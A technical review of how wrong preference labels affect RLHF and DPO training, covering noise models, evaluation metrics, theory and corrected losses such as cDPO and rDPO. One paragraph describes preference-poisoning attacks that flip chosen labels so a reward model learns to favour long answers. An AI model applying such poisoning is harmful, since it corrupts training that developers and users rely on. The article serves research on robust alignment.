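# Robustness of preference-trained language models to corrupted feedback: evidence from sentiment generation and helpful-harmless dialogue

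## Preference training, the two test tasks and the ways labels go wrong

Preference training is a stage in building a language model in which developers adjust the model using preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better (chosen) and the other as worse (rejected). The labels come from paid annotators, another language model or a scoring program, and some are wrong. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) put the share of wrongly labeled pairs at 20 to 40 percent of those that developers use. A wrong label pushes the model towards the worse response, and the amount of harm depends on the training method, the task and which labels are wrong.

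### Training with a reward model

The standard method for preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described an early version for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. RLHF now usually has three phases.

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they take a model already trained on a large body of general text and train it further on good examples of the task. This produces the reference model. They then sample pairs of responses from it, collect labels, and fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

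Getting from labels to numbers takes an assumption about how labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and makes the chance that an annotator picks one response over another depend only on the difference:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

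Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance. Developers fit the reward model by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the dataset, which makes the observed labels as probable as possible.

In the last phase the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the language model towards responses that score well. The quantity to maximise is

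average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the output distribution of π has moved from that of π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. With β near zero, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response; with a very large β, the model stays where it started. The penalty has a practical purpose. A reward model is reliable only on text like the text it learned from, and Ziegler and colleagues point out that a model free to chase a sentiment score would drift into incoherent text.

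### Direct preference optimization

RLHF in this form requires a separate reward model and constant sampling from the language model during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective in one step. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution to the maximisation above:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

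Here Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one and which nobody can compute in practice. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the Z(x) term is the same for both responses, so it cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a label purely through the probabilities that two language models assign to the responses. Developers can therefore fit the language model to the labels directly, with the loss

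L = −log σ(z)

z = β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. Each of the two terms in z is an implicit reward: it is positive when training has made the response likelier than it was under the reference model, and negative when training has made it less likely. Their difference z is the margin. A positive margin means that the model orders the pair as labelled.

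At the start of training, the model being trained and the reference model are identical, so the margin z is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If, for example, β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, z rises to 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. The formula has no explicit KL penalty, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model.

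DPO weights each pair by σ(−z), where z is the pair's margin. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one in proportion to this weight, so pairs that the model currently orders incorrectly count most. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate into meaningless text. When some labels are corrupted, however, the weighting can give wrong labels more influence than correct ones. Suppose the model has already learned to order a type of pair correctly, with a margin of 3. A correctly labelled pair of that type has a weight of about 0.05, while a pair with its label swapped has a margin of −3 and a weight of about 0.95, roughly twenty times as much. Much of the work on corrected losses consists of changing this weight.

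In theory, DPO and RLHF with PPO have the same optimum, but they optimize for it differently and with different finite data. Most of the evidence about wrong labels for the two tasks below comes from DPO, so it may not fully apply to PPO.

### Two test tasks

In sentiment generation, a model is given the opening of a film review and should continue it positively. Ziegler and colleagues ran an early version with excerpts from books, using a sentiment classifier in place of a human annotator. Rafailov and colleagues instead used the first two to eight tokens (words or pieces of words) of reviews from the film site IMDb. GPT-2-large, a 2019 model that they had fine-tuned on IMDb reviews, wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, giving six pairs per opening and 150,000 in all. SiEBERT, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be positive, scored every continuation, and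 the higher-scoring one in each pair was labelled as preferred. The labels are therefore free of error by construction, and the same classifier can score the trained model's output.

In helpful-harmless dialogue, a model answers user messages that range from questions about astrophysics to requests for relationship advice. The training pairs come from the AI company Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with language models and pick one of two replies at each turn. The crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply in ordinary conversations, but in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour they picked the more harmful one, which then counts as rejected. The version that Rafailov and colleagues used holds about 170,000 dialogues. There was no independent score for which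 reply was better, so they asked GPT-4 to compare their model's replies with the chosen replies in the test data. They also had no ready-made reference model, so they made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the chosen replies alone. A wrong label can therefore do harm twice, first by putting the worse reply among the examples that the reference model imitates, and then by reversing the comparison in preference training.

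Researchers use the two tasks together because each makes up for a weakness in the other. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) and *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) both report results on the two tasks. With film reviews, an experimenter can swap an exact share of the labels, such as 20 percent, and measure how much the true score falls. But this score is true only because the experimenter defines it that way, and it may not match what people prefer. Ziegler and colleagues trained one model on a review classifier's scores and another on 5,000 human comparisons, then showed people continuations of book excerpts from both. People preferred the text from the model trained on human comparisons in 77 percent of cases.

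The dialogue data contains real human judgments, an unknown share of which are wrong. A run with "0 percent noise" on this data therefore still includes wrong labels, and injected errors do not simply add to the existing ones. If 20 percent of the labels were already wrong and an experimenter swapped the labels on a random 20 percent of all pairs, 32 percent would end up wrong rather than 40, because some swaps would correct existing errors.

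For the helpfulness half of the data, Gao and colleagues trained a large reward model on the human labels and treated its scores as the truth. They used those scores both to generate new labels and to judge the results. This gives dialogue a checkable score, but one that includes any errors the reward model had learned.

### Kinds of corruption

Papers differ on what makes a preference label wrong. Gao and colleagues count a label as wrong when it contradicts the ordering by true reward. Chowdhury and colleagues start from labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model and count only those that some later process reversed. Under Bradley-Terry, an honest annotator picks the lower-reward response 27 percent of the time when the reward gap is 1. Only Gao's definition counts those labels as errors, so a "noise rate of 20 percent" can mean somewhat different things in two papers.

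The simplest kind of corruption is the random flip. Every pair has the same probability ε, below one half, of having its two responses swapped, regardless of their content. With ε = 0.2, a glowing review is labeled worse than a scathing one in a fifth of such pairs, and pairs of lukewarm reviews are mislabeled just as often. Stray clicks are a natural real-world example. Labels with random flips no longer follow the Bradley-Terry formula, because the chance of a correct label can never exceed 1 − ε, however large the gap in quality. At ε = 0.2, an enormous gap produces the same labels as a gap of about 1.4 would without flips.

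Annotators probably err more when two responses are close in quality. Gao and colleagues simulate this by having the better response win with probability σ(gap/γ), where the gap is the difference in reward and a higher γ makes labels less reliable. On the dialogue data, γ = 0.53 made 20 percent of labels wrong. With that value, a pair of responses whose rewards differ by 0.2 is mislabeled about 41 percent of the time, and a pair whose rewards differ by 2 about 2 percent of the time. These labels still follow the Bradley-Terry model, with every reward divided by γ.

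Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) test a harsher version on simulated robots in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. They rank pairs by how close their scores are under the learned reward model, then flip the labels on the closest pairs, up to a chosen share. Those labels are consistently reversed, whereas labels on close pairs in Gao's version are close to random, so the two versions pose different problems for a learner even at the same overall noise rate.

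When a program supplies the labels, some will be wrong because its reward model is imperfect. Gao and colleagues simulate these errors by adding a random error, drawn from a bell curve, to the true reward of each response and using the distorted scores to choose the labels. Suppose an accurate answer deserves 2.0 and a vaguer one 1.5. If the reward model underrates the accurate answer by 0.3 and overrates the vaguer one by 0.4, it scores them 1.7 and 1.9, and the label flips. Small gaps are easier to overturn than large ones, so these errors are also more common among pairs with similar rewards. The simulated errors are independent, which makes them easier to learn from in this respect than the errors of a real reward model. A real model that overrates confident-sounding answers, for example, will tend to do so repeatedly.

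With such a pattern, the chance of a flip depends on a feature of the pair. Li and colleagues use a general function that gives each pair its own flip probability. If the function is constant, every pair is equally likely to be flipped, as with random flips. One feature they consider is similarity. Similar items can still differ greatly in quality, as when two nearly identical scenes differ in one small but important detail that the annotator misses.

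For language, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip probability depend on the responses' length, their perplexity (how improbable the text is under a language model) and their implicit rewards. Length matters because long texts tire the reader, so two 600-word answers about tax law might be mislabelled more often than two one-line answers. The length features stay the same if the two responses trade places, so they affect how often the label is wrong without favouring the longer response. Xu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a single flip rate for all content is unrealistic. Their main experiments, however, generate the flips with a randomly initialised formula over these same features, so they test a remedy for such errors but not how closely real annotators follow the pattern.

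An adversary chooses which labels to flip to produce a particular result. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), the attacker wants a reward model that favours long answers, so the attack selects pairs in which the chosen response is much shorter than the rejected one and swaps their labels. A typical target would be a pair in which a crisp correct answer beat a rambling one. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that this type of attacker can alter labels in a fixed dataset but cannot write new comparisons or set rewards directly. Because the attacker can still choose which pairs to corrupt, the noise rate alone is a poor measure of the danger.

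Wu and colleagues distinguish "pairwise noise", in which the worse of two reviews is labelled as the better one, from "pointwise noise", in which the text itself is poor. If two film reviews are both aimless chatter but the slightly better one is labelled "chosen", the label is still correct. In their sentiment experiments, they introduced pointwise noise during supervised fine-tuning by mixing in text that GPT-2-large had generated before it was trained on any reviews, and they left the preference pairs unchanged. This weakens the reference model but makes no label wrong, so it does not count towards the noise rate ε.

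## How robustness is measured

To measure how much wrong labels harm a model, experimenters train the same model several times on the same preference pairs, flip a different share of the labels each time, and score the results. Some scores rate the text the trained model writes, while others measure how well it ranks existing responses. A training method can appear robust by one kind of score but not by the other.

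### Mean reward and KL divergence

In sentiment generation, experimenters usually measure robustness by the mean ground-truth reward. They have the trained model continue a set of review openings, score each continuation from 0 to 1 with the sentiment classifier, and average the scores. The standard deviation helps interpret the mean. For one noisy run, Chowdhury and colleagues report a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The standard deviation would be that large if about 88 percent of the reviews scored close to 1 and the rest close to 0, so the model was probably writing a minority of plainly negative reviews and few lukewarm ones.

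Models trained on clean labels score 0.99 in the same experiment, close to the scale's maximum, so the scale cannot separate two methods that both do well. The classifier also rates only sentiment, so a continuation that repeats "a wonderful film" six times may score as highly as a fluent paragraph. The mean also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable words, so Chowdhury and colleagues repeat the measurement at several temperatures.

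Many papers plot reward against KL divergence from the reference model instead of reporting reward alone. Each checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, is one point on the plot, and the better method has more reward at the same KL. This matters when labels are noisy, because flips slow training as well as misdirecting it. Wu and colleagues found that KL grew more slowly over one pass through the film-review data when they had flipped 10 or 30 percent of the labels. Final reward alone cannot show whether such a model learned the wrong thing or just learned less. In a similar check on dialogue with 40 percent of labels flipped, a model trained with their corrected loss, Dr. DPO, had a KL of 7.96, against 8.32 for plain DPO, so its higher win rate did not come from moving further from the reference model.

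A model can have a large KL without being damaged. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on the helpful-harmless data and had a judge compare their responses with the reference model's. DPO won 85 percent of comparisons at a KL of 17. Their method, which adds training on the model's own responses, won 88 percent at a KL of 47.

Within a single method, however, quality tends to rise with KL and then fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β. The win rates fit the curve

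R(d) = d(u − v log d), where d = √KL

with u and v as fitted constants, which peaks at d = e^(u/v − 1). Runs with a loose KL constraint did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. This complicates any comparison made at the end of training. If both the clean and the noisy model have passed the peak, the slower movement that flips cause can look like an advantage.

### Held-out preference accuracy

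Dialogue has no true reward, so many papers report held-out preference accuracy. The experimenter takes pairs that the model has not trained on, computes the implicit reward of both responses, and counts how often the chosen response has the higher reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a general definition that awards one point for ranking a pair correctly and half a point for a tie. Random guessing scores 50 percent on average. The measure takes little compute because it needs neither generated text nor a judge.

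*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar-sounding measure, ranking accuracy, as the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response ten times as likely as the chosen one, and training triples the probability of the chosen response but leaves that of the rejected response unchanged. The implicit rewards are now in the right order, but the model is still more than three times as likely to write the rejected response. Chen and colleagues prefer raw probabilities because text is sampled from the model itself, not from its ratio to the reference model. The drawback is that longer texts have lower probabilities, and chosen responses are usually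 longer.

Both measures suffer from wrong labels in the test set. If a model orders a fraction a of pairs correctly, and a fraction ε of the test labels are wrong, the model agrees with a label in two cases: when both are right and when both are wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent,

measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε

With a = 0.9 and ε = 0.25, this gives 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. A perfect model would score 0.75. An error rate of 25 percent is realistic, since *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) cites reports of more than 25 percent inconsistent feedback in the helpful-harmless data.

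The formula rearranges to ε + a(1 − 2ε), so noisy test labels also shrink the differences between methods. At ε = 0.25, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 5. An experimenter who knows ε can recover the true accuracy with a = (measured accuracy − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If ε is 0.25, the 63.6 percent that Wu and colleagues measured for DPO without added flips would correspond to a true accuracy of about 77 percent.

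It is a strong assumption that the model's errors are independent of the annotators' errors. If annotators wrongly favour long answers, a model trained on their labels will learn to do the same and will agree with the faulty test labels. If 25 percent of the test labels were wrong, a model that copied every annotator error would score 100 percent while ordering only 75 percent of pairs correctly. A correction for random errors would not reveal this.

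### Win rate and its judges

The win rate is the share of test prompts for which a judge prefers the response that the trained model writes to an opponent's response. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue mathematically for using win rate over other measures. They require that a score rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response, and that each comparison count in proportion to how often the prompt and the two responses occur. They prove that only win rate meets both conditions, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probability. Accuracy on fixed pairs fails the second condition because the pairs may contain text that the model would almost never write. Mean reward meets both conditions if the Bradley-Terry model holds, because it is then a transformed win rate.

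The number means little without the opponent and the judge, and these differ between papers on the dialogue data:

| Experiment | Opponent | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reference model | Reward model with 11 billion parameters |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Dataset's chosen response | Llama-2-13b-chat for the small model, GPT-4 for the larger one |
| Wu and colleagues | Dataset's chosen response | GPT-4 |
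| He and colleagues | Reference model | GPT-5.2 |

A win rate of 50 percent against the reference model means that training brought no net gain. Against the dataset's chosen responses, it means that the model does as well as the replies crowdworkers picked. The opponent can also be a strong outside model. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2 uses responses from a version of GPT-4, so a small model can improve a great deal and still lose most comparisons. DPO on the helpful-harmless data wins 54 percent of comparisons in Wu's experiment and about 85 percent in He's. Much of that gap probably comes from the weaker opponent in He's experiment, although the models and judges also differ. Chowdhury and colleagues report the percentage improvement over the reference model's win rate, but not the win rate itself. An improvement of 24 percent could be a rise from 20 percent to about 25 percent, or from 40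 percent to about 50 percent.

Judges also make mistakes. Gao's reward model supplied the training labels too, so evaluating with it cannot reveal its errors. General-purpose language models avoid this problem, but they often disagree with people. Gao and colleagues list disagreement rates of roughly 28 to 30 percent between AI labellers and humans on the helpful-harmless data, though some of this must come from human error. Random mistakes by a judge pull every win rate towards 50 percent, by the same arithmetic as wrong test labels. If 20 percent of verdicts are reversed, a true win rate of 70 percent appears as 62 percent.

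Systematic bias is more troublesome because it can favour one method over another. Language-model judges tend to favour long responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a model trained on GPT-4o preferences that wrote about 200 characters more per response than a comparison model. The paper attributes the GPT-4o-trained model's low AlpacaEval 2 score to the benchmark's correction for length. DPO tends to amplify a preference for length in its training data. Flipped labels can weaken or reverse that preference, so they may change a win rate just by changing response length. Judges can also favour whichever response comes first, so He and colleagues randomise the order. Chen and colleagues note that in several studies, judges missed violations of the user's instructions.

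Win rates also vary by chance. With 1,000 test prompts, as in He's experiments, a win rate near 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 points, and with 500 prompts the margin is more than 4 points. Many published differences between corrected losses are no larger than these margins.

### Reading a degradation curve

A degradation curve plots any of these scores against the noise rate. Gao and colleagues drew one for random flips and for each of their two simulated kinds of annotator error, using win rate against the reference model and repeating each run 5 to 10 times. The curve shows how far the score drops from that of the model trained on clean labels. Its slope shows how much a little more noise lowers the score at each noise rate, and it is rarely constant. Below 30 percent noise, another 10 points of noise lowered the win rate of Gao's models by less than 10 points,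 but above 40 percent the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30. An average slope would therefore overstate the harm from added noise at moderate rates and understate it at high rates.

The curve also shows where training starts to do more harm than good. In Gao's experiments, training still helped at 45 percent noise but did harm at 50 percent, where the labels carry no information. When the opponent is the reference model, this point is where the win rate crosses 50 percent. With other measures, the experimenter has to score the reference model too. Wu's DPO model won 49 percent of comparisons with the chosen responses after training with 40 percent of labels flipped, but this does not show that training made it worse, because the reference model might have won even fewer.

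For real dialogue data, the horizontal axis shows only the injected label flips. If 20 percent of the original labels were wrong, increasing the injected flips from 0 to 40 percent would raise the actual noise from 20 to 44 percent, and the curve's starting point would include damage from the existing errors.

Even a model that is never trained has a flat curve, so a flat curve does not prove that a method is good. Corrected losses reduce or reshape the influence of labels, which can hurt performance when the labels are right, so they also need to be compared with plain DPO on clean data. In Wu's dialogue experiment, rDPO beat DPO by 53.5 to 49.0 percent after 40 percent of the labels were flipped, but trailed it by 52.2 to 54.4 percent with no added flips. Because the original dialogue labels already contain errors, sentiment generation offers a cleaner version of this test. With an assumed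 noise rate of zero, rDPO is identical to DPO and automatically matches it on clean data. The informative comparison uses the setting that a developer would have chosen without knowing the noise rate.

Fujisawa and colleagues propose a much stricter standard, under which a robust method should learn the same model parameters even when many labels are wrong. A stable win rate does not show that a method meets this standard, because models with different parameters can win equally often.

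### Does accuracy predict the quality of generated text?

Chowdhury and colleagues report a strong correlation between accuracy on clean test data and average reward. They also offer a theoretical reason for it. When the models belong to a simplified class and the training responses vary enough to cover the relevant features, the error in the average margin and the shortfall in reward have bounds of roughly the same size. Film reviews fit these conditions fairly well because the reference model writes the test pairs and the classifier labels them without error.

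On broader tasks, however, models can give good responses despite low ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured raw ranking accuracy for well-known chat models that people used because their responses were good, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT. Most scored below 60 percent on common preference datasets. DPO's loss partly explains this. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability that is higher than the preferred response's by c, DPO orders the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.13. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on the helpful-harmless data, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the wrongly ordered training pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest.

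They then tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during training. Both rose while the model was close to the reference model, but as it moved further away, accuracy kept rising while win rate fell. Most noise experiments measure implicit-reward accuracy instead of ranking accuracy, so this result alone does not show whether implicit-reward accuracy tracks win rate. Rafailov and colleagues measured implicit-reward accuracy in their summarisation experiments and found little or no correlation with win rate for DPO. Another loss, IPO, showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

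Zhang and Ranganath explain how a model can rank a pair correctly and still generate worse responses. For example, a prompt might have a good response A, a mediocre response B and a bad response C, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 30, 30 and 40 percent. After training on a pair that ranks A above B, the probabilities could be 20, 5 and 75 percent. The margin has risen from 0 to β log 4, so the loss is lower and the pair counts as correct. But the model now writes the bad response three times out of four, and the loss doesn't penalise this because C isn't in the pair.

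Newer work on the helpful-harmless data shows the same separation. He and colleagues found that DPO's held-out accuracy, measured with implicit rewards, kept improving as KL grew, while its win rate peaked and then declined. They also sampled two responses from the current model for each of 1,000 prompts and checked how often the implicit reward and GPT-5.2 ranked the same response higher. Agreement fell from 60.3 percent early in training to 54.6 percent at the end of one pass through the data. Some of that fall could be due to the model's responses becoming more alike and harder to tell apart. The loss in win rate can also be small. In one of their tuned DPO runs, the win rate fell only from 84.7 to 84.4 percent.

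In noise experiments, accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure of how well a model has learned the intended ordering, but a poor substitute for judging its text. In Wu's results for Dr. DPO, accuracy fell from 66.2 percent with no added flips to 58.8 percent with 40 percent flips, while win rate rose from 56.7 to 61.7 percent. Random flips add no information about good responses, so the rise more likely reflects chance, the judge's preferences or a change in how far training had moved the model than any benefit from worse labels.

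## What mathematical analysis predicts, and how a loss can be corrected

### What random flips do to a preference

Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p, and random flips then reverse a share ε of the labels. By the same arithmetic as for wrong test labels, the corrupted data show A as the winner with probability

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Flips therefore multiply every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. This factor is positive as long as ε is below 0.5, so the same response is still preferred, but by a smaller margin.

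With unlimited data, DPO would learn the margin z at which σ(z) equals the observed probability p̃. That margin is the log-odds, log[p̃/(1 − p̃)]. If p is 0.9, the margin is 2.20 on clean labels. At ε = 0.2, p̃ falls to 0.74 and the margin to 1.05. At ε = 0.4, p̃ is 0.58 and the margin is 0.32. Because z is β times a log ratio, a small β turns these differences in margin into much larger differences in the odds of A against B. With β = 0.1, training would multiply those odds by about 3.5 billion on clean labels, about 35,000 at ε = 0.2 and about 25 at ε = 0.4. A model that fits noisy labels perfectly therefore stays closer to the reference model, which is consistent with the slower growth in KL that Wu and colleagues saw on film reviews.

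Label flips shrink the log-odds of strong preferences the most. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, a 60 percent preference keeps about 60 percent of its log-odds, while a 99 percent preference keeps 29 percent. Because the shrinkage is uneven, it also changes the relative sizes of the reward gaps. Suppose A beats B by a reward gap of 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 4. After flips at ε = 0.2, the gaps implied by the labels are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. No three rewards can produce these gaps, because the gap between A and C must be the sum of the other two. DPO therefore can't fit all three exactly, but it still ranks A above B above C if all three comparisons are equally common.

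With limited data, flips can also reverse the order. If five people label a pair with p = 0.9, their majority vote gives the right order 99 percent of the time with clean labels, 89 percent at ε = 0.2 and 65 percent at ε = 0.4. Flips multiply the preferred response's expected lead by 1 − 2ε but don't reduce the random variation proportionally, so the number of labels required grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Preference datasets rarely have five labels for one pair, but a model can pool evidence from similar pairs.

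### When ordinary training still finds the right order

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, worked out when this pooling succeeds. Their theorem covers DPO and two related losses: IPO, with the squared error (z − ½)², and SLiC, with max(0, 1 − z). It gives an upper bound on the share of new, correctly labelled pairs that the trained model puts in the wrong order.

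The analysis reduces the task to a choice between two one-token answers. The model represents each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. Half of the points are scattered around one direction, and the correct answer for them is the opposite of the answer for the other half, which are scattered around a different direction. Every label has the same chance ε of being flipped. Because the flips are spread evenly across both groups, they largely cancel out and barely move the boundary that the model learns between the groups.

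Let d be the number of dimensions, N the number of training pairs and k a measure of how tightly the points cluster. With high probability, the error is at most a constant times

exp(−dk² / (5(2 + k)))

for any noise rate up to one half minus a term proportional to ((2 + k)/k)·√(log N / N). Increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 shrinks the square root from 0.083 to 0.011, so the tolerable noise rate moves towards 50 percent. Clustering matters even more. With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, the exponent is about −273 for k = 1 but only −6 for k = 1/8. For loosely clustered data, N has to grow at least as fast as 1/(k²(1 − 2ε)²) to keep the error low.

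Near ε = 0.5, the error rises almost linearly towards 50 percent. Training with 60 percent of labels flipped is equivalent to training on the opposite task with 40 percent flipped, so the error curve is symmetric about its midpoint and has no curvature there. Well-separated data therefore produce a curve that is flat at first and then steep, much like the win-rate curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

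The theorem assumes that the two directions are far enough apart and that training stops while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Longer training could let a large network memorise individual flips.

Im and Li tested the prediction by fully fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, IPO and SLiC. They used Anthropic's persona data, which consists of short statements that someone with a particular trait would or would not make. They avoided the helpful-harmless data because its existing errors would hide how accuracy changes at low flip rates. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 50 percent in steps of 5 points and averaged 10 runs. On "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average representations of the two groups of statements were 18.3 units apart, accuracy held up to a higher flip rate. On "desire to remove safety precautions", where the distance was 5.1,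 accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the groups more widely and withstood flips better, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both counts.

The ordering matches the theory, though the comparison covers only two traits and three models. The representations also had nearly equal lengths, as the sphere assumption requires. The theory's assumptions fit helpful-harmless dialogue much less well, because there the model compares two long replies and the prompt alone does not determine which is better. The theory also covers only ranking, which can improve while the generated text gets worse.

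### Putting the flip rate into the loss

A natural correction is to include the flips in the model of how labels arise. Chowdhury and colleagues begin with this version of the DPO loss:

−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)]

They reject this loss because its average over noisy labels differs from the clean DPO loss. With unlimited data, however, it is still smallest when σ(z) equals the true p, so it recovers the clean margins. The two losses they compare in their experiments combine the ordinary loss, L(z) = −log σ(z), with the loss for the reversed label, L(−z).

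cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, averages them:

L_cDPO = (1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z)

At ε = 0.2, cDPO gives 80 percent weight to a preference for the chosen response and 20 percent to a preference for the rejected one. The logarithm of an average is never below the average of the logarithms, so the cDPO loss is always at least as large as the flip-aware loss above, and lowering it lowers an upper bound on the flip-aware loss.

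rDPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

L_rDPO = [(1 − ε)L(z) − εL(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why, consider a pair whose correct label gives a margin of z. With probability 1 − ε the label stays correct, and the loss is the one just given. With probability ε the label flips, and L(z) and L(−z) are swapped. When the two cases are averaged, L(−z) has coefficients −ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and +ε(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which cancel. The coefficient of L(z) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The average rDPO loss therefore equals the clean DPO loss, so rDPO is unbiased. For example, at ε = 0.2 and z = 1, the loss is −0.02 with the correct label and 1.65 with the flipped one. Their average, weighted 80 to 20, is 0.31, the same as L(1).

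The identity L(−z) = L(z) + z makes the difference between the methods plain:

L_cDPO = L(z) + εz

L_rDPO = L(z) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]z

cDPO adds a penalty for large margins, and rDPO adds a bonus. A pair's weight in each training step is σ(−z) under DPO, σ(−z) − ε under cDPO and σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε) under rDPO.

Under cDPO, the weight reaches zero at z = log[(1 − ε)/ε], which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2. Above that point the weight is negative, so training reduces the margin. This limits how confidently the model can memorise a wrong label, but it also shrinks the margin further after flips have already shrunk it. For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, flips lower the observed preference to 0.74, which reduces the margin from 2.20 to 1.05. cDPO's target is lower still, at 0.644, which corresponds to a margin of 0.59. With unlimited data and the right ε, rDPO would restore the margin to 2.20.

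rDPO pays for this by pushing harder on every label, including the wrong ones. Its weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues accept that rDPO takes larger steps in the wrong direction on flipped pairs. They argue that correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so the average step is still in the right direction and larger than DPO's.

The bonus also leaves the loss with no lower bound, because as z grows, L(z) approaches zero while the bonus keeps lowering the total. If many similar pairs constrain one another, the flipped ones limit the margins. But a large network can fit each pair almost separately, and it can then lower the loss indefinitely by increasing every margin in the direction of its label, even when the label is wrong. DPO also favours ever-larger margins then, but the weight it gives each pair shrinks as the margin grows.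 In practice, rDPO relies on short training or limits on the model to stop this growth.

Developers also have to supply ε. The theory assumes that they know it, but Chowdhury and colleagues tuned it on the dialogue data. If the true rate is ε and the developer assumes c, rDPO with unlimited data learns the preference

½ + (p − ½)(1 − 2ε)/(1 − 2c)

When p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, assuming c = 0.1 corrects the preference only partially, to 0.80. Assuming c = 0.26, a modest overestimate of ε, turns the preference into certainty (1.00), so the margin grows without limit.

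### What the rDPO guarantee covers

For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the reward of the rDPO model falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to

[1/(1 − 2ε)] · √(d/n)

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of trainable parameters. Flips multiply this bound by 1.7 at ε = 0.2 and by 5 at ε = 0.4. The bound falls with the square root of n, so keeping it constant takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. By this measure, 10,000 pairs with 40 percent of labels flipped are worth about 400 clean pairs.

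The same factor appeared in the five-annotator example and in Im and Li's analysis of uncorrected losses. rDPO corrects the average size of the margins, but it cannot recover information the flips destroyed. It also makes the loss on individual pairs far more variable, with a variance of ε(1 − ε)z²/(1 − 2ε)² on each pair. At ε = 0.4 and z = 3, the standard deviation is about 7.3, while the clean loss is 0.05.

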